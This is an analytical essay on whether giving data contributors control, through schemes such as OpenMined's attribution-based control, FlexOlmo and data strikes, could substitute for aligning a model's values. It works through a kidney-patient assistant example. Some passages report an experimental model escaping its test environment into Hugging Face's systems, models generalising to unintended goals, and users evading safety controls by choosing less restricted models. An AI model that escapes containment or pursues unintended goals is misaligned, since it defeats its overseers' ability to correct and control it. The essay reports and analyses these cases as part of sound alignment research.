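# Can Distributing Control Among Data Contributors Substitute for Aligning Model Values?

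## What it means to control a model's data and what it means to align its values

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous quantity of text and other records. Two groups shape what it produces. Data contributors are the people and institutions whose text, records, ratings or other data the model learns from or consults. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and decides how it behaves. Developers put much effort into value alignment, which means making a model pursue acceptable goals and stay within acceptable limits, including in situations nobody foresaw.

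Contributor control is any arrangement in which data contributors, often together with users, decide how the contributed data affect a model's behaviour. One example is attribution-based control, which the non-profit OpenMined describes in *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)*. Under this plan, data owners choose which predictions their data support, and users choose which sources they rely on.

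People usually argue for these schemes on grounds of consent, or of access to data that owners now keep to themselves. A bolder argument, the substitution claim, is that if the right people control the data, nobody needs to align the model's values. Andrew Trask of OpenMined holds that whoever controls an AI's training data "gets to decide how that model will behave". If Trask is right, and thousands of hospitals, publishers and private individuals held that control, they would decide how the model behaves, and no company would have to write down a set of values and train them in. Trask's remark does not go that far, but it is the natural starting point for the substitution claim.

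Suppose a company builds a medical assistant that draws on data from three contributors. A hospital supplies patient records and treatment protocols, a publisher supplies textbooks and journals, and a patient forum supplies years of posts. A woman with chronic kidney disease asks the assistant which painkiller she can take for her back. The hospital's protocols rule out ibuprofen for such patients, and the publisher's textbook describes the damage the drug can do. On the forum, several people with her condition report that they take it every day and feel fine.

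### How developers make a model, and who decides what

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer sets a network's parameters to random values, feeds it text, and adjusts the parameters to make it better at predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the result a "base model", which is generally not yet fit for practical use. A base model given the question about painkillers may well continue with three more questions in the same style, because forum threads often go that way.

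*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes this stage in unusual detail. The team's largest model learned from 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Much of the pretraining data was synthetic, meaning generated by software, and the team's pipelines produced about 10 trillion such tokens. The team chose the proportions by running small experiments and using them to predict how each mix would score on benchmarks at full scale. The chosen mix relied heavily on web text, whose writers had no say in the decision. The team then trained the model on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of more carefully curated data, a stage called mid-training. This data included more long documents, more worked reasoning and records of AI agents carrying out tasks.

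Commercial developers collect training data in several ways, and a contributor's control depends on which one they use. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers its model Claude Opus 5, lists public datasets, pages gathered by the company's own crawler, commercially licensed collections, other private datasets, synthetic data and physical texts the company acquired. It also lists chats and coding sessions from users who sent feedback or otherwise allowed the use. If the medical assistant's developer worked in the same way, the hospital would supply its data under a contract and could bargain over terms. The publisher might sell a licence, or might find that the developer had bought the books and scanned them. The crawler would probably collect the forum's pages unless the forum's operator had posted an instruction to stay out.

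Such instructions have become somewhat more specific. Anthropic uses separate robots to gather training data, to index pages for search and to fetch pages to answer a user's question, and a site owner can block each one separately. Since 30 October 2026 the company has also recognised a general "no AI training" signal. Blocking the training robot covers only the site's future material.

None of these choices lets a data owner allow some uses and refuse others. The forum cannot let its posts inform answers about living with dialysis while keeping them out of answers about doses. OpenMined's paper *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* calls this "use bundling", because a data owner must help with every prediction a model might make or with none. According to OpenMined's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI Through Attribution-Based Control*, hospitals,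 banks and research institutions mostly withhold their data because sharing it means giving up control permanently.

Post-training shapes how the base model behaves. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in three steps. First, the developer trains the model on demonstrations, which are questions paired with good answers. Second, the model writes several answers to the same question, people rank them, and the developer trains another model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Third, the developer adjusts the original model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

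The mathematics is short. In the standard version the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B rises with the difference *r*(A) − *r*(B). The last step then maximises

average *r* − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those it gave before this step, and β sets the price of drifting. Without that penalty the model can slide into strange text that happens to score well. For contributor control the important part is *r*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats human feedback as partial observations of one underlying utility function. Suppose a nurse, a pharmacist and a forum member all rate the assistant's answers on ibuprofen. Their judgements go into a single score, and the score keeps no record of who judged what.

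Raters are data contributors too, but they have little control because the developer hires them and sets the task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage that the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas reproduces, mentions workers on data platforms who select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The ratings such workers give don't always reflect their own values. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) cites research in which annotators put what they took to be the client's expectations ahead of their own perspectives.

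Sometimes an AI model rates the answers instead of a person. An AI judge is cheaper and can work at far greater scale, although it may pass on its own biases. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that the company has its model Claude rank possible answers and generate other training data with the help of a constitution that the company itself writes and publishes.

Reinforcement learning can also work without anyone's preferences. Where a program can check the outcome, the developer rewards success. According to the practitioners' handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference tuning entirely for reasoning and agent work. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its flagship this way, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while knowing when to abstain. It then merged them into one model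 and filled the remaining gaps with demonstrations. Whoever writes the checking program decides what counts as success. For the medical assistant, the hospital's old cases might supply the test questions, but the developer decides to reward a correct diagnosis and not a kind explanation. Data from earlier training still matter, since this kind of training "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes".

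A description of the intended behaviour governs all these steps, and at the leading companies the developer writes it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that any OpenAI employee may propose changes to the company's description, the Model Spec, and that staff from several departments approve the final text, with public feedback as one input. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that an October 2026 revision keeps the same division of roles: OpenAI sets the boundaries, companies that build applications direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Supplying data gives a person no place in that chain. Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), has named lead authors and describes itself as the "final authority"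 on the company's vision for the model.

Peter and Devlin describe an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans helped draw up principles for an Anthropic model. The public's list overlapped little with the company's, and according to Peter and Devlin, the company adopted only one of the publicly voted principles in its later models. They class this and similar projects as consultation, in which people give input but somebody else decides.

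Data can also enter after training, when an assistant looks things up while it answers, and here a contributor's choice takes effect quickly. If the publisher blocks the robot that fetches pages for users, the assistant has to do without those pages, whatever it learned from the textbooks in training. *A Democratic Data Pipeworks*, an online text on data and public AI, follows the route from human knowledge to records, datasets, models and working products, and argues that people can steer a model by changing the flow of data without touching its internals. Contributor control is an attempt to make that steering deliberate and precise.

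### Which values, and whether the model holds to them

"Alignment" covers two problems, and it is easy to mistake an argument about one for an argument about the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes the normative problem of which values or principles a system ought to have from the technical problem of building them in so that the system reliably acts on them.

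For the medical assistant, the normative question is how it should answer questions about doses. Forum members might want plain answers, since many of them manage their own illness and are tired of being told to see a doctor. The hospital might want every such question to end in a referral. Engineering can't show which of them is right. Even if they agreed, for example, that the assistant must ask about kidney function before recommending any painkiller, there would still be the technical question of whether the trained assistant actually does so, including when the user writes in Basque, is in a hurry, or wants the advice for her father.

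Gabriel also distinguishes two aims for alignment. The modest aim is to tie a system to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, while the ambitious aim is to align it with the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. The substitution claim is easier to defend under the modest aim, so the fair test uses that aim. The contributors then only need to produce a medical assistant that behaves acceptably, not the best possible one.

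The normative and technical parts of alignment affect each other. Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can first solve the technical problem and then load whatever values they like. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, so it may suit moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism, better than theories built on rights that no amount of total benefit may override. A patient's right to refuse treatment, for example, is hard to express as points in a score. The review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) finds that researchers still commonly use the normative and technical labels, and warns that this separation obscures how the two interact.

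Some researchers hoped to avoid choosing values by having machines infer them from human behaviour. Gabriel replies that this still requires a choice about values, because someone must decide whose behaviour the machine should learn from and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. People can also be mistaken, so a record of what they do or believe cannot by itself establish what anyone ought to do. The forum posts about ibuprofen, for example, are honest and numerous but give bad guidance.

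That argument counts against inferring values from data alone, but it does not rule out contributor control. Under contributor control, people make decisions about the data, and those decisions could be a procedure for choosing values. Gabriel thinks the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and he looks for fair processes that might identify them. A defender of the substitution claim can offer contributor control as one such process, but would still need argument and evidence that it is a good one.

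The technical question has its own difficulties. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models do not yet fully match its specification. Training may lag behind the latest text. It can accidentally teach something that conflicts with the text. It does not cover every situation that arises in use. And a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes. The last problem is the most troublesome. Suppose every kidney patient in the assistant's training examples had the diagnosis typed at the top of the record. The assistant might learn to be careful only when the diagnosis appears there, and would then recommend ibuprofen to the woman with the bad back, who mentions her kidneys in passing.

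Anthropic's account is similar. Askell and colleagues write that a given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and they give this as a reason for humans to keep the ability to correct it. Anthropic's *Alignment* research page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that the company observed during tests and in its own use of Claude. In these cases, the developer alone chose the values and still could not be sure the model would have them. Letting other people choose the values would not, on its own, make it easier to train a model to have them.

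### What would count as a substitute

Contributor control substitutes for value alignment if the scheme would suffice without any work on the model's values. In a test of the medical assistant, the hospital, the publisher, the forum and the users would keep every power the scheme gives them, but nobody would shape or check the model's values. There would be no constitution, lessons in when to refuse, ratings for harmlessness or tests for deception. The assistant would still be trained for competence, since it has to write readable sentences and know its pharmacology. Contributor control is a substitute if the assistant's conduct would still meet the standard people would set for a well-aligned assistant. The same standard has to apply in both cases, including in unforeseen situations, because a lower one would make the test too easy to pass.

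Distributed control substitutes for value alignment only if nobody, including the contributors, has to work on the model's values. If the hospital's doctors write a thousand sample conversations to teach the assistant caution, they are doing that work themselves, though they may do it better than others would. A scheme that depends on such work is a new way of aligning values rather than a substitute for it. The scheme can rely on contributors deciding, for their own reasons, whether to supply or withhold data and how much weight to give them in particular answers. Controlling data and aligning values can overlap, as when a hospital gives its overdose protocols extra weight because it worries about overdoses.

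A complement to value alignment makes it work better or cost less, but would not be enough alone. For example, the forum's members might notice that the assistant talks down to people with chronic illness and withhold their posts until the developer corrects it. Their pressure would help improve the model's values, but the developer would still do the correcting.

A constraint removes options from a model regardless of its values. If the hospital can block the use of its records in any prediction made for an insurance company, one kind of harm becomes harder to commit, but the assistant's conduct on every other question doesn't change.

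An arrangement can be both a complement and a constraint, and either may be well worth having, but neither is a substitute. Much of what people say in favour of contributor control could be true even if it cannot substitute for aligning a model's values. For example, it could respect consent or limit what a powerful company can do with other people's work.

### The six premises

For the substitution claim to hold, six things must all be true.

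1. Behaviour divides by source. It is possible to identify what each contributor's data do to a given answer, and to change that effect while leaving the rest alone. When the hospital declines to support an answer about painkillers, its influence on that answer really does go away.

2. The contributors' combined choices are acceptable. The hospital favours caution, the forum favours frankness, and the publisher would like people to read its journals. An aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many choices into one decision or one pattern of behaviour, has to make of these an answer that is fit to give to a patient.

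3. The result survives withdrawal. A contributor who can say yes can later say no. If the hospital removes its data after a quarrel over fees, the assistant must remain safe without the protocols that warned against ibuprofen.

4. Nobody captures the scheme. Control stays spread among the many people it is meant for, and does not end up with the largest publisher, the forum's owner, an intermediary who bargains for the hospitals, or the developer who runs the software.

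5. Outsiders are protected. A third party is someone affected by a prediction who is neither its user nor a contributor to it. If a user asks how to sedate an elderly relative without the relative noticing, the relative has no data in the system and no setting to change, and the scheme must protect her anyway.

6. The choices fix the model's goals. What the model comes to pursue is what the contributors' choices point towards, and not some other aim that fits the same data equally well. An assistant that learned from records of satisfied patients might aim to make people well. It might equally aim to make them feel reassured, and in most of the records the two would look alike.

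The second and fourth premises belong mainly to the normative question, because combining choices is a way to decide which values the assistant will act on, and capture changes who decides. The first, third and sixth belong mainly to the technical question, because they concern whether the trained system does what the choices require, whether it keeps doing so after a contributor leaves, and whether it would do so in an untested case. Protecting outsiders involves both questions, because someone has to decide that the relative's safety counts even though she takes no part in the scheme, and the assistant then has to refuse the request.

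The order of the premises also matters. There is little point in asking how the hospital's and the forum's choices combine unless each choice has its own effect, and a scheme must produce acceptable behaviour before anyone can ask whether that behaviour lasts. A single false premise defeats the substitution claim, but a scheme that fails as a substitute may still work well as a complement or a constraint.

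## Proposals that give control to data owners and users

Attribution-based control (ABC) is the most detailed proposal for giving contributors and users control of data. It requires that owners choose which predictions to support and that users choose their sources. In OpenMined's wording, owners control how much intelligence they give to each prediction, so their choice is a matter of degree. Owners include people who supply data, computing power or skilled work. Trask and Strahm, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, describe ABC as a set of criteria rather than a particular technology, so any system that meets them qualifies.

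Together, the conditions mean that a source can shape an answer only if its owner offers it and the user asks for it. The hospital can't impose its protocols on a woman who prefers the patient forum, and she can't draw on records that the hospital withholds. Neither condition limits what the answer contains.

### Copying and addition

OpenMined blames the lack of such control on two operations, copying and addition. The copy problem is that a party loses control over every later use of the information it gives to another. If the hospital sends its records to the medical assistant's developer, it has to trust the developer to keep to the terms. The problem recurs if the developer publishes the model's weights (its parameters), because anyone who downloads them can use the model as they like. OpenMined rejects both open and closed models because in each case whoever holds the model controls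 it alone.

Trask and Strahm also think that most owners don't sell their data because the buyer gets a copy and can then compete with them in selling the data or the insights in them. They think this is why so much data stays out of AI. They put the world's digital data at about 180 zettabytes, and the largest training set of known size at no more than 180 terabytes. The gap is much smaller for text, which is what language models mostly learn from. *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, OpenMined's position paper on ABC, estimates that people write roughly 3,500 times as much each year as the largest training sets contain.

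The paper illustrates the addition problem with two sums: 1 + 6 = 7 and 2 + 5 = 7. Someone who sees only the 7 cannot tell which numbers went into it. Training a neural network involves a vast amount of addition of this kind. At each step, software works out how every example would change the model's parameters, and then adds the changes together:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

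Here gᵢ is the gradient for example i, the direction in which moving the parameters increases the error on that example, and η sets the step size. The sum in brackets is the 7. The next step starts from the new parameters, so the hospital's records also affect what the model later learns from the forum. The paper puts the number of paths by which examples can influence the result at up to (w × n)^t, for w weights, n examples and t steps. For a toy network with ten weights, ten examples and five steps, that limit is ten billion.

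That makes it hopeless to trace every path, but attribution is still possible in principle. The sum has lost the information, but if the developer still has the training files, it could train the assistant again without the hospital's records and compare the two versions. For a large model this would be prohibitively expensive. Cheaper methods exist, such as influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one example counted for less, but the paper regards them as an unsolved research problem. The addition problem is therefore a serious practical obstacle, because an owner who has to pay for a second training run to find out what her data did does not have much control.

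### Keeping the sources apart

OpenMined's remedy is to replace some of the addition with concatenation, or putting things side by side. If a system stores "1, 6" instead of 7, anyone can still see both numbers and add them later.

The paper proposes keeping addition for part of the model. Grammar, logic and arithmetic appear throughout the data and nobody owns them, so the model can mix them freely in a "dense" section that all sources share. Knowledge that belongs to particular sources, such as the rules of chess or a company's manufacturing process, would go into "sparse" sections divided by source. In the medical assistant, the shared section would handle writing clear sentences, and the hospital's section would hold the rule against ibuprofen.

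To sort one kind of knowledge from the other, the paper suggests differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one contributor can affect a result. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one contributor's data, and any set of outcomes S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one contributor can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. Engineers usually achieve this by capping each contribution and adding random noise. The noise is normally meant to hide individuals, but OpenMined would also use it as a filter. Information that remains detectable despite the noise must be common to many sources and can go into the shared section. The rest must be specific to a source and would stay outside that section, where the model can look it up when needed.

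The paper's examples are all facts or skills. It does not discuss which section would hold honesty, or caution with patients who don't mention their kidneys. Such habits presumably appear in many sources, so they would pass the filter and end up in the shared section, which no contributor controls. That matters a great deal if contributors' control is supposed to replace value alignment, but little if the aim is to persuade hospitals to share their data.

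The design depends on three hypotheses that, according to the paper, still need empirical validation. The general separability hypothesis is that privacy filters can separate common knowledge from source-specific knowledge in a neural network. The source-specific separability hypothesis is that engineers can divide the sparse, source-specific part by source, so that each owner has a section to control. The synthesizability hypothesis is that a system can combine sections from different sources efficiently.

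The paper does cite encouraging results. RETRO, a model that looks things up in an external database, matched GPT-3 with about 25 times fewer parameters. Other results come from MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits. A method called PATE, which trains separate "teacher" models on separate slices of the data and has them vote, reached 98.5% accuracy with differential privacy, against 99.2% without. Another experiment with differential privacy cut accuracy from 98.3% to 90%, and training separate models on unevenly divided data and averaging them cut it from 98.69% to 96.29%. These results suggest that separation can cause little loss of performance if the method is good. However, they measure accuracy, and reading handwritten digits involves few value judgments.

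Trask and Strahm are more confident than the position paper. They call ABC "an achievable present reality" whose components exist but have not been assembled, and they propose that DARPA, the US defence research agency, run a programme to assemble them. Their list of components includes mixture-of-experts models such as FlexOlmo, whose modules different owners can train separately, and model merging, which combines the weights of independently trained models. According to OpenMined's 2026 post *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, ABC does not prescribe how to combine models, but it works most readily when each one stays identifiable, and merging their weights makes it much harder to recover who contributed what.

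*Examining Data Compartmentalization for AI Governance* (2024) explores similar partitions with more modest aims. It considers dividing training data into groups with different levels of risk, permitted uses and expiry dates, and leaves open whether existing techniques are suitable for policy problems.

### How owners could enforce their choices

Even if a model were perfectly partitioned, whoever had a copy would control it. OpenMined proposes to address this with "structured transparency", a set of techniques from cryptography and distributed computing. These are meant to keep inputs and outputs private, let people verify both, and ensure that the right parties can allow or stop a computation.

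With federated computation, queries run where the data is stored. A hospital, for example, runs each query on its own server and returns only the result, so it doesn't have to hand over a copy of its records. It can also decide case by case whether to respond.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. Suppose the hospital, the publisher and the forum each give a treatment a private score, and want to know only the total. The hospital splits its score of 7 into 20, −9 and −4, keeps the first piece and sends one to each of the others. The publisher splits its 4 into −6, 13 and −3, the forum splits its 1 into 5, 2 and −6, and they share the pieces in the same way. The hospital now holds 20, −6 and 5, which add up to 19. The publisher's pieces add up to 6 and the forum's to −13. The three announce these subtotals,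 which add up to the correct total of 12, without anyone revealing a score. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which the pieces a party receives reveal nothing about the others' scores.) If one party refuses to announce its subtotal, the others can't finish the calculation, so the technique can give a group joint control.

Attestation lets one computer prove to another what software it is running. It often relies on a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. Before the hospital releases a passage, it can check that the recipient's enclave is running the agreed program and not a version that keeps copies. A related tool, the zero-knowledge proof, would let the publisher prove that an article had passed peer review without revealing the article.

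Someone who asks the hospital's server thousands of slightly different questions might be able to piece together one patient's record. Differential privacy also limits what such a person can learn, by adding noise to the answers.

Trask and Strahm compare the overhead of these techniques to the small overhead of encrypted web browsing. The comparison is plausible for enclaves but less so for homomorphic encryption, another technique on their list, which computes directly on encrypted data and has historically been slower by orders of magnitude.

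There is also some tension between privacy and attribution. In the example with the scores, the final 12 reveals nothing about who contributed what, which is OpenMined's complaint about 1 + 6 = 7. Differential privacy limits how far a contributor can move the result. If the guarantee covers each patient, the hospital as a whole can still have a large influence, but if it covers the hospital, the warning about ibuprofen will have hardly any effect. Designers can work around this, but they have to decide whose influence to hide and whose to preserve.

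### One question, step by step

OpenMined's *Federating AI with Attribution-Based Control* describes how a query would pass through a retrieval-based version of the system, in which a model looks up documents before answering. The user could be the woman with kidney disease who wants a painkiller for her back.

Before she asks anything, the hospital's software cuts its protocols into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar subjects. It stores the embeddings on the hospital's own server. The hospital also sets policies on who may ask, what information may leave and what it costs. The publisher and the forum do the same.

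The woman then types her question and selects the hospital and the publisher as sources, but not the forum. The software therefore sends the question only to the two she selected.

Each of their servers checks the question against its owner's policies. The hospital might limit the number of questions per day, have staff review unusual ones, or filter out personal details. The publisher might charge a small fee. Either can decline, but if both agree, each server finds the passages whose embeddings best match the question.

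Finally, the system collects the released passages with their sources, and a language model writes an answer from them. The woman reads that ibuprofen is unsuitable for her, with a citation to the hospital's protocol, and what it does to damaged kidneys, with a citation to the textbook. If the hospital doesn't want its passages to leave its premises, a model on the hospital's server can summarize them, or an enclave can combine the material.

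By late 2026 people could use software that does much of this. OpenMined's *Protocol for Collective Intelligence* presents two products. With Syft Space, an owner uploads documents, connects a language model and sets terms of access. SyftHub is a directory where users find such sources and query several at once. OpenMined does not say there how many people use either product, and in its 2026 post it says it is "now testing" ABC.

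An owner who uses Syft Space can connect a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider, and that model has whatever values its developer gave it. Suppose the woman next asks how to hide a drug in somebody's food. The hospital can decline to support the answer, but a model that learned pharmacology in pretraining can answer without that support, and whether it refuses depends largely on how its developer trained it. So the current software can't show that contributor control works without value alignment, because it runs on models that developers have already tried to align.

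The research behind it is also at an early stage. OpenMined's ABC paper carries the footer of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, but the footer does not show that the conference accepted it. NeurIPS (2025) accepted only 40 of the 496 papers it fully considered for its new position-paper track. The ABC paper is best treated as a position paper that OpenMined publishes on its own website.

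### Alignment with a coalition

The computer scientist Nicholas Vincent defines an AI system as more aligned with a coalition, a group of people who supply data, the more its members know how their data flow to the system, can reason about how changing those flows would affect the system's capabilities, and can make such changes without unreasonable effort or expense.

This gives a number. Someone sets a threshold for each ability and then works out

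alignment with the coalition = members who meet all three thresholds ÷ all members

If the patient forum has 5,000 members and 500 of them meet all three conditions, the medical assistant scores 10% for the forum. It will have separate scores for nurses, publishers and people who write in Basque. Vincent would use these scores much as economists use measures of inequality, to show whether a system is accountable to a few people or to many. For example, a model that someone trains on their own diary would be highly aligned with that one person.

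The definition depends on Vincent's expectation that people who understand where their data go and can easily redirect them will, over time, help the systems they approve of and hinder the rest. This requires competing systems, and he accepts that the definition is of little use where one company dominates. For example, the forum's members can't move their posts to a better medical assistant if there isn't one. He also doubts that individuals have time to manage every record, so he expects organisations to do it for them.

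Vincent's score measures power over a system, not the system's conduct. The assistant could score 100% for the forum and still recommend ibuprofen to kidney patients, because the members either see nothing wrong with it or haven't noticed. If "alignment" meant what Vincent's score measures, the substitution claim would be true by definition, even if the assistant was unsafe. Vincent doesn't use the score that way. He presents it as a complement to other ways of governing AI, such as voting directly on policy or electing legislators, and admits that it has the weakness of not targeting any specific harm.

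Most systems would do badly even on the first ability, since few people know where their data go. In April 2026, Vincent proposed "attestation objects", standard records that would link training data, the work of evaluators and AI outputs along the supply chain.

### Payment, coalitions and leverage

An older group of proposals comes from economics and mainly concerns money and bargaining power. In *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* (2018), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl argued for "data dignity", the idea that people who produce valuable data should be paid for it and should have organisations, called mediators of individual data, to bargain on their behalf. Like a trade union, a mediator would negotiate royalties or wages for its members. It could also set standards for the quality of their data.

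In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, including Lanier and Weyl, made the economic case for paying people for their data. They argued that companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's online lives that belongs to whoever collects it. If companies treated data as labour instead, the people who produced it would earn an income and have a reason to produce better data. The forum's members, for example, would be paid for careful accounts of living with kidney disease. Individuals have little bargaining power against a large platform, so they also wanted institutions such as data unions to counter the platform's power.

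ABC could supply some of the tools for this. OpenMined's *The Rights and Attribution Layer for AI* describes software that logs each use of a publisher's material and pays royalties automatically. It also encourages publishers to form collectives that pool their content and bargain together. Royalties give owners a reason to take part, but a royalty for each use doesn't depend on the quality of the answer, so the forum would earn as much for a bad tip as for a good one.

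Data leverage doesn't require any company's cooperation. Vincent and colleagues developed the idea in *Data Leverage* (2021), and Vincent restates it in *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (2026). The public can already put pressure on companies through boycotts and politics. When a product depends on data, people can also change the data they produce. They can withhold or delete it (a data strike), give it to a competitor they prefer (conscious data contribution), or deliberately corrupt it (data poisoning), though Vincent notes that poisoning is ethically and legally complicated.

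Vincent acknowledges that larger training sets have weakened some of this leverage. In his hypothetical example, one person's data might raise a model's accuracy from 80% to 90% in a dataset of ten people, but add only a thousandth of a percentage point in a dataset of ten million. He sees more promise in scarce data, especially the data and expertise developers need to evaluate their models. There may be only ten specialists who can judge an AI assistant's advice on a rare kidney disorder, and a strike by those ten would hurt the developer. Developers can turn to licensed or synthetic data, but Vincent thinks this only moves the leverage to whatever remains scarce.

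Switching has also become easier, because people can export their chat histories, which are mostly text. When Vincent wrote in March 2026, a boycott of OpenAI called QuitGPT had a claimed 1.5 million participants, and use of Anthropic's Claude seemed to be surging. He called these signals noisy. They are evidence that many people will change products over a company's decisions, but not that the models improve as a result.

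### How much the proposals claim about alignment

None of these proposals says outright that distributing control can substitute for aligning a model's values. OpenMined's introduction to ABC comes closest. It says that many of AI's risks, in areas including value alignment and loss of control, "can be reduced to the lack of attribution-based control". Taken literally, this means that ABC would remove those risks and leave little for value alignment to do about them.

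OpenMined argues that a small group of people at an AI company decides how a model behaves, and that their decisions may not reflect what the public wants. It says ABC would reconnect contributors with users, and so secure "continuous public consent and representation". This is a serious point about the normative half of the alignment problem, but it doesn't address the technical half. OpenMined lists loss of control as a risk, but the introduction never explains how ABC would prevent it.

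OpenMined's *What Is Broad Listening?* makes the more modest claim that nobody can ensure AI serves human values without a way to measure them. "Broad listening" means gathering and combining the views of millions of people while protecting their privacy. One of OpenMined's examples is a person who wants to hear from everyone who has taken a particular medicine. That would help with the forum's posts about ibuprofen, because people whose kidneys had failed would be heard alongside those who feel fine. But it would improve the assistant's facts more than its values, and even after measuring people's values well, developers would still have to train a model to act on them.

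OpenMined's 2026 post on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, treats ABC as a complement to a developer's safety work. According to the post, an experimental OpenAI model escaped its test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of malicious code. The team used an open-weight Chinese model instead. OpenMined argues that ABC could have given a provider proof of where the logs came from and who was asking, so that the provider could consider a narrow exception to its safeguards.

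This proposal would make an exception to a provider's safeguards, so it depends on the provider having them. The post describes maintaining guardrails as one of the real advantages of hosted models, and concedes that in a system with many models, a user can avoid safety controls by choosing the least restricted one. It also doesn't claim that ABC would have stopped the OpenAI model from escaping.

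Other plans for sharing control keep value alignment but change who does it. In *Project Tapestry* (2026), the AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, proposes that countries and institutions train a shared model while keeping their raw data local. Each participant could then make its own version and align it with its own values, using standard methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. A hospital that joined would have more alignment work than it has now.

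In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want public input at every stage of development, including choosing training objectives and deciding whether to build a system at all. They treat alignment as one component of collective control. They think influence over data is not enough, because the people who supply data often have no say in what a system is for.

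## Whether a model's behaviour can be divided by data source

The first premise of the substitution claim is that a model's behaviour can be divided by data source, so that each contributor can change its own effect on an answer and nothing else. Engineers can try to ensure this by giving each source its own part of the model, or they can train the model in the ordinary way and then estimate which data led to which answer. OpenMined's plan depends on separate parts, and its separability hypotheses predict how well these will work. Several research groups have now built models with separate parts, so the predictions can be compared with results.

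### How a mixture of experts works

Language models process text in a stack of layers, each with two main components. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, for example by connecting "it" to "ibuprofen" in the previous sentence. A feedforward network then separately transforms each token's vector, the list of numbers that represents the token.

A mixture of experts replaces the single feedforward network in a layer with several parallel ones, the experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. The example in the Vector Institute's *Mixture-of-Experts* has 16 experts, of which the router picks two. The layer's output is a weighted sum:

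y = Σ softmax(r(x))ᵢ × Mᵢ(x), over the k experts with the highest scores, where r(x) = W x

Here x is the token's vector and Mᵢ(x) is expert i's output for it. W is a table with one row per expert, and the better the token matches an expert's row, the higher that expert's score. The softmax function turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the medical assistant had one expert for each contributor, and a token in the woman's question scored 2 for the hospital's expert and 1 for the publisher's. If the router picked those two and split all the weight between them, the hospital's expert would get about 73% and the publisher's 27%.

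Every token passes through the shared layers, whichever experts the router picks. These layers are everything outside the experts, including attention, the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors, and the output layer that turns vectors back into tokens.

In an ordinary mixture of experts, the developer trains all the experts together on all the data, so no expert belongs to a particular source. Experts don't even correspond reliably to subjects. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this on Command A+, an open-weight model with 218 billion parameters. They identified the experts that the router favoured for maths, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, then switched off each group in turn and measured how much performance fell. They counted a group as a module if switching it off hurt performance on its own subject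 clearly more than switching off random experts did, and at least three times as much as it hurt performance on any related subject.

Only the Arabic group passed under the strictest statistical rule that Salomone and colleagues used. Switching off the maths group cut accuracy by 16 points in maths and by 11 points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, though these figures come from only 25 and 80 questions respectively. The researchers suggest that Arabic separates well because it has its own script and vocabulary, while maths and code rely on parts of the model that other kinds of reasoning also use. The researchers did not test safety.

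A developer who wants modules therefore has to train for them. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) restricted all the tokens in a document to the same pool of experts, so documents on similar subjects tended to use similar experts. Removing three quarters of the experts then lowered performance on a given subject by only about one percentage point, whereas standard mixtures of experts degrade severely under the same treatment. But these modules correspond to subjects, and many owners can hold data on the same subject; for example, the hospital, the publisher and the forum all write about kidneys.

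### FlexOlmo: one module for each owner

FlexOlmo, a system from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities, gives each data owner a module. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which would work as follows for the medical assistant.

The developer trains an ordinary model on public data and gives every owner a copy. The hospital turns its copy into a mixture of two experts, both of which start out identical to the public model's feedforward networks. It freezes one expert and all the shared layers, and trains the other expert on its records. The publisher and the forum do the same on their own computers. Because each new expert learns to work alongside the same frozen public expert, the new experts can work with one another even though they have never trained together.

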